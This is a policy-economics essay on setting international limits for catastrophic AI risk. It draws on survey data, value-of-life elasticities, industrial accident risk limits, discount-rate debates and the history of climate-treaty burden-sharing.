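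*Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic about AI. It cites the more than 80 percent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore who expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI could give the same answer, and confusion is common because some questions about change resemble questions about hope. Singapore is also one of the richest countries in the world, which suggests that region or government policy may matter as much as income.

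Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many of the 30 countries between 2022 and 2025. These figures come from the Ipsos surveys, so they don't independently confirm the Ipsos polls, but they do show that opinion can move quickly. The change is more likely to be in beliefs about a new product than in national tolerance for risk, which would hardly shift in three years. A serious accident might reverse the trend just as quickly, so a government that bases its position on present enthusiasm could lose public support later.

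None of these questions is about extinction or whether companies should slow down. A person can trust a chatbot with homework, expect AI to help the economy, and still refuse a one in 1,000 chance that a later system kills everyone. To compare tolerance for that risk across countries, a pollster would have to describe the benefit, the danger and its probability the same way everywhere. Even then, many people have trouble with small probabilities, and in the median country Pew surveyed, 14 percent of adults had heard nothing at all about AI.

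The polls are more useful on who should set the rules. In the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, 54 percent of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. A limit set by the United States and China alone might therefore meet resistance even in countries that wanted a limit. But ministers don't have to follow the polls, and in many countries AI has not mattered enough to voters for them to punish ministers who ignore their views.

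### What people pay to stay alive

In the two-country example, the poor country accepted twice the risk because v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, was 3 there and 6 in the rich country. The figure of 3 came from an assumption about the shape of the utility curve, which economists can test against estimates of the value of a statistical life.

Researchers use two methods to estimate how much people value a lower risk of death. They survey people about what they would pay for a specified reduction in risk, and they measure how much extra workers earn in jobs with more fatal accidents, after allowing for skill and other differences. Average Americans are willing to pay nearly $1,000, about 1.7 percent of income per head, to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death. People in the poorest countries could not pay that much, because it would take most or all of a year's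 income. They must put a lower dollar value on the same reduction, but it could still be the same percentage of their income.

The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life describes how the dollar value changes with income. If the elasticity is 1, a 10 percent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by about 10 percent. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give a formula for comparing two countries:

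(value of life ÷ income in the poor country) = (value of life ÷ income in the rich country) × (poor income ÷ rich income)^(elasticity − 1)

When the elasticity is 1, the exponent is zero and the last term equals 1. Rich and poor people then value life at the same multiple of income, so v is the same in both countries and the predicted disagreement about AI disappears. If the elasticity is above 1, poor people value life at a smaller multiple of their income than rich people do, and accept more risk for the same percentage growth. If it is below 1, poor people accept less risk than rich people for that growth.

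The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the poor country has a twentieth of the rich country's income and AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption in both. It assumes that people in both countries have equally long to live. The rich country's cutoff is always 1.67 percent.

| Income elasticity | v in the poor country | Highest yearly risk the poor country would accept |
|---|---|---|
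| 0.85 above $8,809 of income, 1.0 below | 7.5 | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 6 | 1.67% |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 7.5% |

Economists have defended values at or near every row of this table. Robinson and colleagues report that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends an elasticity of 1.0 for low-income countries and 0.9 for middle-income ones. The World Bank and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, use 1.2 for both. The twofold disagreement in the previous section's example implied an elasticity of about 1.23, which is close to the World Bank's figure. The OECD's figures would produce a smaller disagreement.

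The top row comes from one of the two-step rules that economists have fitted to survey data. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, also estimated separate elasticities of about 0.55 for richer nations and 1.0 for poorer ones. On these figures, the value of life falls more slowly than income between rich and middle-income countries, then in proportion to income between middle-income and poor ones. The poor country would be slightly more cautious than the rich one, the opposite of what Jones suggested.

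The bottom row uses the average from a review by Robinson and colleagues. They searched for studies in the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at any time in the previous 20 years and found 26 that met their standards. They calculated elasticities of 1.1 to 2.6 from 15 of the estimates, with a mean of 1.5.

The method partly guarantees this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that poor people accept more risk. The team left out 12 estimates as implausible, including any that valued life at a higher multiple of income than in the United States, where the multiple is about 160. In a country poorer than the United States, only a higher multiple could produce an elasticity below 1, so the remaining estimates could not fall below 1. The team also excluded multiples below 20, which would have produced some of the highest elasticities, reasoning that a life should be worth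 at least an adult's future earnings. Both exclusions are sensible for finding usable values, but they make the average a poor test of whether the elasticity exceeds 1.

The high end of the range can't apply to very poor countries either. With an elasticity of 2.6, people with a twentieth of American income would value their lives at little more than one year's income.

A bigger gap in the data is the lack of studies from today's low-income countries, where development stakes may be greatest. The 26 studies cover 15 countries, all of which are now middle- or high-income. Many of the surveys also have quality problems. Someone who understands the question should be willing to pay more for a larger reduction in risk, but only 10 of the 18 surveys checked for this, and only six of those found a significant difference. Even then, the amount often rose proportionally less than the risk reduction.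 Extrapolating from a one in 10,000 private risk to a one in 100 risk for everyone is therefore unsafe in any country.

The choice of method can matter as much as the difference in income. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies and value a life at about 160 times income per head. The OECD uses surveys and values a life at 98 times income per head. If v is 6 at the American multiple, it is about 3.6 at the OECD's, which raises the cutoff for AI risk from 1.67 percent to about 2.8 percent. This increase is most of the gap between the rich and poor countries in the original example, even though both multiples are estimates for rich countries.

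Two governments could therefore both follow respectable economic advice and reach different limits, or the same one. Robinson and colleagues recommend that analysts repeat their calculations with several elasticities and check whether the conclusion changes. In AI negotiations, a delegation that presented a single elasticity as fact would be choosing its risk limit when it chose that number.

### Limits on industrial accidents

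Governments have had to decide how much risk of mass death to permit from chemical plants, refineries and gas stores. Their rules come closer than any survey of citizens to an official position on acceptable catastrophic risk.

Many of the rules limit the risk to an individual. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Netherlands limits the yearly risk of death to one in a million for places such as homes, schools and hospitals near a hazardous site.

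A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between a plant that might kill one neighbour and a plant that might kill a thousand at once. Engineers use a frequency–number (F–N) curve to make that distinction. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least that many people. A regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

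The slope of the limit line reflects a country's attitude to large disasters. Under the British guidance, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. This is a single point, which engineers often extend into a line on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The traditional Dutch guide value requires such an accident to be a hundred times rarer.

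| Deaths in one accident | British point, extended as a line | Traditional Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1 billion per year |

At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch limit is 10,000 times stricter than the British one, though the countries are neighbours with similar incomes. The practical difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, because a British operator below the limit must still reduce the risk further where that is reasonable, and Dutch authorities could approve a plant above their guide value if they justified the decision. Even so, two rich governments can set very different written limits without either being reckless.

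Some developing countries have limits as strict as the Dutch one, at least on paper. Malaysia's environment department uses a yearly limit of one in a million for residential areas near hazardous plants and one in 100,000 for neighbouring industrial sites. China's 2018 national standard for hazardous chemicals is stricter for the most sensitive places, such as schools and hospitals, where the yearly risk from a new plant must not exceed about one in 3 million. One would expect these limits to be looser than the European ones if tolerance of mass death simply rose with poverty.

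Regulators often borrow numbers from abroad, so a strict limit may reflect the training of a country's engineers more than the wishes of its people. Its effect also depends on inspectors, honest accident data and the willingness to close a profitable plant. Two middle-income countries can't represent the poorest ones, many of which have no numerical limit at all. Even so, the limits show that a government can want rapid industrial growth and still commit in writing to a very low risk of death.

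Nobody designed these lines for AI, and they give strange results when applied to it. For an accident that killed eight billion people, the British line would allow a chance of about one in 800 billion per year, roughly ten billion times lower than the 1.67 percent cutoff in Jones's model. Part of the gap comes from the benefits, since a chemical plant offers its neighbours little that another site could not provide, whereas Jones assumes that AI makes everyone 10 percent richer each year. The two approaches also weigh deaths differently, since his formula has no special penalty for killing many people at once.

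For smaller disasters, governments could have a real dispute over the slope of the line, which sets how much rarer a disaster must be when it is ten times as large. Suppose they wanted to limit the risk of an AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people. The British line would allow an annual chance of one in a million, and the Dutch line one in 100 billion. No laboratory could show that an AI system met the Dutch limit, and probably none could show that it met the British one. Governments would therefore have to translate the limit into a capability threshold, as well as agree on the slope.

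## The Stern–Nordhaus dispute and the discount rates governments use

Governments setting a limit on frontier AI may have to weigh clinics that open next year against a disaster decades away, so their decision can depend on the discount rate. Economists argued about that rate after the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the UK Treasury in 2006. Stern called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first economic models of the climate, preferred modest cuts at first and larger ones later.

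### How the two rates arise

Both men used a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. η describes how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and is the same number as risk aversion in Jones's model. With η at 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. With η at 2, it is worth a quarter as much. If our descendants will be richer than we are, a loss of $100 will hurt them less than it would hurt us, so even someone who cares equally about every generation will discount it.

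The table compares Stern's choices with those in Nordhaus's 2007 model.

| | ρ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of a loss of 100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 |

The same damage counts about fifty times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes Stern's rate as much lower than those in traditional climate models. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that the case for extreme immediate action depended on this low rate. Pure time preference explains only part of the gap. If Stern had used Nordhaus's 1.5 percent for ρ and changed nothing else, the rate would have been 2.8 percent, and the loss would have counted as 6.

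Some press coverage confused ρ with the whole discount rate. Quiggin (2006), in *reviewing the stern review again*, pointed out that a near-zero ρ does not make the discount rate for money near zero. Roughly, Stern's choices mean that a 1 percent change in income matters equally whoever experiences it and whenever it happens.

### Ethics against markets

Stern defended a low ρ on ethical grounds, arguing that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their wellbeing for less, so the only good reason to discount it is that the person may never exist. His 0.1 percent is the assumed yearly chance that humanity dies out, which adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century.

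Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, reply that a respectable tradition going back to David Hume allows people to care more about those closer to them. They think most of the world's public agrees. This principle fairly describes how parents behave, but it would be an awkward basis for an AI treaty, because a government allowed to favour the living over the unborn for being closer could also favour its own citizens over the foreigners the treaty is supposed to protect.

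Nordhaus also criticized the low ρ with a hypothetical case, quoted in the Cato Institute's *nordhaus vs stern*. In it, scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's test, people today should pay 15 percent of the world's yearly consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The sum is so large because growth raises the future loss in dollars as fast as it reduces the weight of each dollar. That leaves only ρ, at 0.1 percent a year, to discount the loss, and at that rate an endless loss adds up to about 1,000 times its yearly size. A rough calculation gives 8 percent of consumption rather than 15, still a very large sum. A defender of Stern could answer that the payment happens once while the loss never stops. Anyone who distrusts forecasts for 2200 can lower the probability of the damage without giving its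 victims less weight.

The market-based argument compares spending money to prevent future damage with investing it. At a return of 5.5 percent, one dollar grows to about 211 dollars in a century. If preventing $100 of damage a century from now costs $5 today, our descendants would be much better off if we invested the $5 and left them the proceeds.

But nobody has set up such a fund, and any generation along the way could spend it. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, also accuses critics of overlooking problems with market information and paying too little attention to how large the damage could be. If a disaster made people poorer every year, g would be negative. With Stern's values, a 1 percent yearly fall in consumption gives a discount rate of −0.9 percent, so later losses would count for more than present ones.

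Market returns also include a reward for risk. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) separated this reward from the risk-free rate. For risk-free benefits, their version of the Ramsey formula gives 1.875 percent, after subtracting half a percentage point for rare economic disasters. Inflation-linked British government bonds yielded about 2 percent in June 2026, so the ethical and market methods almost agree on risk-free benefits in Britain. They differ more on the extra rate for an average risky project, which is about 0.5 percentage points by the ethical method and 1.9 by the market method.

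### Same ethics, different growth

Two governments can share Stern's ethics and still use very different discount rates. With ρ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, a country that expects growth of 1.5 percent a year has a rate of 1.6 percent, and one that expects 6 percent growth has a rate of 6.1 percent. A loss of 100 in thirty years counts as about 62 today in the slow-growing country and 17 in the fast-growing one. The fast-growing country's government cares as much about the future, but expects its people to be almost six times richer by then. Few countries have kept up such growth for thirty years, and a government that expects a slowdown should use a lower rate.

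This difference applies to fixed sums of money, such as the cost of rebuilding a port. But a year of good health does not become less valuable when people get richer, so the British Treasury has discounted health at 1.5 percent, leaving out the 2 points that its old general rate included for growth. Freeman and Groom would rather convert health into money, let its price rise by about 2 percent a year, and then discount it like anything else, which gives nearly the same result.

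### The rates in official use

| Government or bank | Rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3%, down from 3.5% | 2026 |
| United States, public projects in general | 7% | 1992 rule, back in force since April 2025 |
| United States, regulations | 3% and 7% | 2003 rule, back in force since 2025 |
| United States, water projects | 3.25% | October 2025 to September 2026 |
| India | 8% over 30 years, 6% over 50, 4% over more than 100 (a proposal) | 2018 |
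| China | 8% | 2006 |
| African Development Bank | 12%, common in its road appraisals | 2000s and 2010s |

Britain's old discount rate of 3.5 percent came from the Ramsey formula, with 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 2 for growth, and 1 for catastrophe and similar risks. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury announced the cut in September 2026. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

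American rates have followed returns on investment more closely, and also change with the party in power. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the old rates of 3 and 7 percent with 2 percent, or 3.1 percent for projects of average risk. The Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the 2023 rules for public projects and restored those of 1992. The present value of a benefit of 100 in thirty years fell from 55 at the 2 percent rate to 13 at 7 percent. Dams are unaffected because water projects have a separate rate, which PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) gives as 3.25 percent.

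*Reassessment of National Parameters for Project Appraisal in India* (Murty, Panda and Joe, 2018) estimated discount rates for NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute. Its proposed rates fall for longer projects because future growth is uncertain. *Discounting the Climate Future*, a brief from the Delhi research institute TERI, urges India to adopt a social discount rate for public projects, which suggests that India had no standard one, and warns against using market interest rates instead. By contrast, *Ideal Social Discount Rate (SDR) for Public Sector Projects in India*, from the country's rural development bank, NABARD, warns that too low a rate would lead to excessive public investment and crowd out private firms. Where capital is scarce, money spent on a dam may displace investment in a factory with a high return.

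China's figure comes from the third edition of the National Development and Reform Commission's *The Economic Assessment Method and Parameters for Capital Construction Project* (2006). It is close to the American 7 percent and to rates in other rich countries, such as Australia's 7 percent and New Zealand's 8 percent. New Zealand bases its 8 percent rate on returns on capital, and also has a 2 percent rate based on social time preference. Freeman and Groom conclude from such comparisons that there is no single correct answer. A high official rate is therefore weak evidence that a government cares little about the future.

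Officials chose all these rates for projects such as roads, dams and hospitals, not for extinction risks. Freeman and Groom suggest that catastrophic AI disruption, like nuclear war and asteroid strikes, may be a case where nobody can assign meaningful probabilities and discounting is "toothless". In such cases they would use other methods, such as choosing the policy that would leave the least regret in the worst case, though they admit that these methods are complex and largely untested. They also warn that people often claim probabilities can't be estimated when estimating them is only difficult.

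For projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend a rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3. A government might argue that AI safety research belongs in this group. A benefit of 100 in thirty years would then be worth 64 today rather than 41.

### When the rate matters to an AI limit

The discount rate cancels out in Jones's model, where gains and losses begin together and last forever, but it matters if the gains come first. Suppose an AI gives a country gains of 2 a year for thirty years, followed by an expected loss of 100. The slow-growing country, with a discount rate of 1.6 percent, would value the gains at 47 today and the loss at 62, so it would refuse the AI. The fast-growing country, with a rate of 6.1 percent, would value the gains at 27 and the loss at 17, so it would accept.

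That disagreement disappears if the loss consists of lives and people value their lives at a constant multiple of income. In the fast-growing country, a loss worth 100 at today's incomes would be worth about 574 in thirty years, or 97 today after discounting. The slow-growing country would also get 97. Both would refuse, even if the yearly gains rose with income too. Negotiators who applied their official discount rates for roads to a catastrophe that killed many people would overstate their disagreement.

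They could still disagree about ρ, especially if unborn generations count. Imagine that a ten-year pause in frontier AI would cost everyone a tenth of their wellbeing in each of those years, and would remove some chance of immediate extinction. Assume also that population and wellbeing per person otherwise stay constant for ever. The pause is worthwhile if the chance it removes is larger than:

10% × (1 − e^(−10ρ))

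With Stern's ρ, the pause has to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points to be justified. The cutoff is 1.4 points with Nordhaus's ρ and about 0.5 points with Britain's ρ of 0.5 percent. New Zealand's guidance allows any ρ between zero and 2 percent, so the cutoff could be anywhere from zero to 1.8 points. At a ρ of zero, any reduction in the danger would justify the pause, because the lost future is endless and none of it is discounted.

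### Splitting the difference

Negotiators who cannot agree on a rate could average the present values their rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. The American economist Martin Weitzman showed that this is the right method when the correct rate is uncertain. A loss of 100 in a century has a present value of 25 at 1.4 percent and 0.5 at 5.5 percent. The average is about 12.7, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1 percent. Averaging the two rates instead gives 3.45 percent, at which the present value is 3.4. The equivalent rate is 2.9 percent for a loss thirty years away and approaches 1.4 percent for very distant losses, because the present value at the higher rate adds almost nothing to the average.

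This is one reason several governments use lower rates for the distant future. Freeman and Groom recommend that Britain's rate fall from 3 percent to 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75, and to 2.25 percent for the fifty years after that. But Weitzman's argument fits a single decision-maker who is unsure which rate is right. Two governments that are each sure of their own rate have no obligation to accept the average, and the one with the higher rate would lose by accepting it whenever the danger is far in the future.

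### Payment now, restraint later

Governments with different discount rates can also trade. Suppose restraint on AI would cost an impatient country 10 a year for thirty years and be worth only 8 a year to a patient one. No yearly payment would satisfy both. But at the impatient country's discount rate of 8 percent, the cost is worth about 113 today, and at the patient country's rate of 3 percent, the benefit is worth about 157. Both would be better off if the patient country made a single payment between those amounts at the start.

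Part of this payment is in effect a loan, which the impatient country repays through later restraint. If it could borrow at 3 percent elsewhere, it would value the cost of restraint at 196 and the deal would fail. The deal therefore suits countries that need money now for power stations or hospitals and can borrow only on bad terms.

But once it has the money, the impatient country saves 10 a year by breaking its promise. A new government may feel little obligation to keep that promise when its predecessor has already spent the payment. The patient country could lose more than the remaining years of restraint, since one dangerous release might cause the catastrophe it paid to prevent.

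Paying in yearly instalments would give the impatient country a continuing reason to comply. Without another penalty, however, each instalment would have to be at least 10, and the patient country would pay no more than 8. A deal could still work if the impatient country also lost 6 a year in trade or access to advanced chips after a breach. The patient country could then pay 57 at the start and 5 a year afterwards, because the impatient country would lose 11 a year by breaking the agreement and save only 10.

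## How the climate talks divided the burden

Since 1992, governments have argued in the UN climate talks over who should give up growth to reduce a danger they all face. Rich countries had grown rich by burning coal, oil and gas, so poorer countries saw a limit on emissions as a limit on their incomes.

In the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, adopted that year, governments agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should therefore take the lead. The article that sets out these principles also gives every party a right to sustainable development. In the preamble, governments acknowledged that most past emissions came from developed countries, and that developing countries' share would grow as they met their people's needs.

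This wording contains two reasons for rich countries to do more: they caused more of the problem and can afford to do more about it. These reasons can imply different burdens for the same country. South Korea, for example, became rich recently, so it has plenty of money but a shorter record of emissions than Britain. The convention has no formula for weighing the two reasons.

### Four ways to share a cut

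India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other ministers in March 1995 that developing countries had no responsibility for causing climate change, and complained that economists treated rich countries' past emissions as "sunk costs". The letter appears in *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995), by the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group. The institute calculated that industrial countries had produced 83 percent of industrial carbon dioxide since 1860. Critics of assigning the burden by historical responsibility object that most of the people responsible are dead and did not know they were doing harm. Defenders reply that those people's descendants inherited the wealth.

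The institute itself preferred equal emissions per person. It argued that everyone has an equal claim to the carbon that can safely be emitted, and that no other principle could win worldwide agreement. The rule is simple, but it ignores differences in climate and income. For example, a wealthy family in Delhi would benefit from the low emissions of its poor neighbours.

Others argued that the burden should depend on ability to pay. An article in the New Statesman (2008) argued that Western countries have more room to cut because more of their emissions come from luxuries. It contrasted an African farmer feeding his family with an American dermatologist flying to Las Vegas. A principle based only on wealth would place the same burden on two equally rich countries, even if one had clean power stations and the other burned coal.

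The philosopher Henry Shue (1993), in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, wanted to protect the emissions that people need to live. He opposed cutting emissions wherever it was cheapest, because the cheapest cuts might come from people with no alternative. *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* explains that he worried carbon markets would price the poorest people out of energy. Greenhouse Development Rights, a framework that Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and colleagues developed in the late 2000s, turned a similar idea into a formula. It exempts income below about $7,500 per person a year, and the associated emissions, then divides the burden according to what remains. Because it counts individuals, rich people in poor countries have to contribute too.

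The example below shows how much the choice of principle matters. A rich country has 100 million people who each earn $40,000 and emit 10 tonnes a year. A poor country has 400 million people who earn $5,000 on average and emit 2 tonnes each. One in ten of them earns $20,000, and the rest earn less than $7,500. The rich country produced 80 percent of past emissions. Together the two countries must halve their yearly emissions, from 1,800 million tonnes to 900 million.

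| Principle | Rich country's cut (million tonnes) | Poor country's cut (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical responsibility | 720 | 180 |
| Equal emissions per person | 820 | 80 |
| Ability to pay, by total income | 600 | 300 |
| Right to develop, by income above $7,500 | 780 | 120 |

The rich country is assigned most of the emissions cuts under every principle, but the poor country's share varies almost fourfold. Each government can therefore choose a respectable principle that suits it. A country could also meet its share by paying for cuts elsewhere, so the table can be read as a division of costs. The last row leaves out the part of the Greenhouse Development Rights formula that counts past emissions.

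### The value of a life in 1995

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, faced a dispute over a chapter comparing the damage from warming with the cost of preventing it. Its economists, led by David Pearce of University College London, valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the figures reflected what people were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death.

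Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute said the chapter made inaction look cheaper than action. By his account, it put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2 percent. David Pearce denied that the chapter was a case for doing nothing.

Nath called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" in the letter. At a meeting in Geneva in July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, also lists Peru among the objectors. The delegates wanted every life valued equally, preferably at the higher figure. Some people in rich countries agreed that the figures were indefensible. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called them "ludicrous".

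David Pearce answered that people with different incomes value risks differently, and that there was no scientific basis for applying the highest value to everyone. He also said using an average would hardly change the conclusions. That is plausible, because an average is much lower than the value the delegates wanted. If warming kills one person in a rich country and nine in poor ones, the loss is $2.4 million at the chapter's values. If a fifth of the world's people are rich, the average value of a life is $380,000 and the loss is $3.8 million. At the rich countries' value, the loss is $15 million.

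Meyer had another objection, which is harder to answer. The economists assumed incomes in poor countries would stay low, while the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed they would rise. The chapter therefore undervalued future victims even by its own method.

IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, and the chapter's authors refused to change the chapter, so the summary was revised instead. According to Times Higher Education, a revised version stated that the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. In December, a British minister told Parliament that the summary approved in Montreal in October already recorded reservations about the method (Hansard, 1995). Global Dashboard later said that the authors redid their analysis, but this conflicts with David Pearce's statement that the chapter was complete and could not be changed.

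In its next assessment, the IPCC's *Working Group III* described a compromise that used one average value per life, about a million euros, for every country. Using a single value is equivalent to weighting dollars by income, as log utility does in Jones's model. The IPCC conceded that this value isn't what individuals would pay.

An AI treaty that valued lives unequally would probably meet the same resistance. Delegates in Geneva vetoed a ratio of 15 to 1, and the ratio in the two-country example from Jones's model was 40 to 1. But equal values also suited the delegates' economic interests, because they strengthened the case for cuts that rich countries would have to make. With AI, a higher value for lives in poor countries would raise the calculated cost of a catastrophe, which would support a stricter limit than a government hoping for fast growth might want. It would also raise the value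 of the lives that AI medicine could save, and the same government could use that to argue for a looser limit.

### Kyoto's fixed list

The convention differentiated responsibilities by listing the developed countries of 1992 in Annex I, including Russia and other former communist states in Europe. Governments could add a country to the list only with that country's consent. At Kyoto in 1997, they set binding targets for the listed countries but none for developing countries. The targets averaged about 5 percent below 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012.

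The US Senate had already rejected this arrangement. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that set new limits for developed countries without setting specific limits for developing ones in the same period, and any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it for a vote, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

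China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, while the list still exempted it. The average Chinese person emitted far less than the average American, so China could defend its exemption by citing emissions per person, while American senators attacked it by citing total emissions. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) blames overly optimistic negotiators who did not consider what American politicians would ratify. The dispute over China's status has outlasted the protocol, and in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

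According to *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009), the expected successor to Kyoto still had enforceable limits for developed countries and looser norms for the rest. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with a shared temperature goal and pledges that each country chooses for itself. Its more than 190 parties must submit increasingly strong pledges but have no legal duty to achieve them.

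The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits this freedom with attracting countries that Kyoto's strict targets had put off. It adds that a government can promise little and rely on others, or promise something infeasible, and that other governments may hesitate to criticise it because they have missed their own targets. Even with this freedom, President Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement in both of his terms.

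### The money

At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to provide developing countries with $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. Weise (2026) reported in *Rich countries meet climate aid goal but face pressure* that they first met the target in 2022, with $115.9 billion. The total reached $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024.

Much of this money is lent or invested rather than given by one government to another. The campaign group Eurodad, in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, attributes the latest success to private finance and development banks rather than to more direct public funding. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts private finance at $30.5 billion in 2024. Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion, about 7 percent of the total and less than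 they received in 2022. A commercial loan for a solar farm in a middle-income country counts towards the target, but does little to persuade a much poorer government that rich countries have kept their side of the bargain.

At Baku in November 2024, governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, objected after the deal had passed, calling it "a paltry sum" and "little more than an optical illusion", according to Arab News' *Developing nations slam ‘paltry’ $300 billion climate deal*. Her complaint has some support, because climate finance rose by about 8.6 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and would need to rise by only 7.4 percent a year to reach $300 billion in 2035.

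Even that growth is now in doubt. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that most multi-year public pledges expired in 2025, and that Britain is the only major donor to have made a new one. Pledges for the next few years come to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion in recent years. Germany, France and Japan may still announce more, but nobody expects any from the United States.

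Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) reports that the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, set a goal of tripling finance for adaptation, the work of preparing for a hotter climate. A year later in Antalya, Turkey, governments adopted many smaller decisions but could not agree on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation or on an overall political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the text, which had no clear commitment to curb fossil fuels or increase finance.

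In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the collapse on the EU's insistence on language about moving away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, and report that many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weak terms on finance. But they also describe some small island states and least developed countries siding with the EU against the Arab Group, the African Group and others. Poor countries that fear the danger most can want a stricter limit than poor countries that depend on the activity causing it. The same split could appear over AI, for instance between a state with fragile banks and hospitals and one that hopes to host data centres.

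The sums are also small compared with those in the two-country AI example. Assuming developing countries outside China have about 5.5 billion people, climate finance in 2024 came to roughly $25 a person, and the 2035 goal would be about $55. In the example, the poor country needed at least $80 a person each year to leave the AI off at a 2 percent risk. This rough comparison suggests that rich countries would have to pay more per person for restraint on AI than they have paid for the climate, and without relying on loans.

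### Who would count as a developing country?

An AI treaty that exempted developing countries, as the World Bank defines them, would immediately repeat the Kyoto problem because it would leave out China's frontier AI companies. American senators would have the same reason to refuse it, and a national security reason as well.

Negotiators could avoid this by setting conditions for any company that trains a system above a capability threshold, wherever it is based. Few countries would have obligations at first, and nobody would need to decide whether China is still developing. But the argument over fairness would return when a country such as India reached the threshold and asked why the leaders had been free to grow rich first. The Harvard International Review notes a fear that limits on AI development would stop less-developed countries from catching up.

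India could make only part of its case on AI from historical responsibility. Past emissions used up some of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon safely, but past AI models have not used up a shared allowance of risk. An argument based on the leading countries' head start, and the income from it, is closer to one from ability to pay.

Equal shares per person would make little sense for AI. If the world accepted a yearly catastrophe risk of one in 10,000, a country with 1 percent of the world's population would be allowed to cause a risk of one in a million. That limit would be as hard to verify as the British one for industrial accidents.

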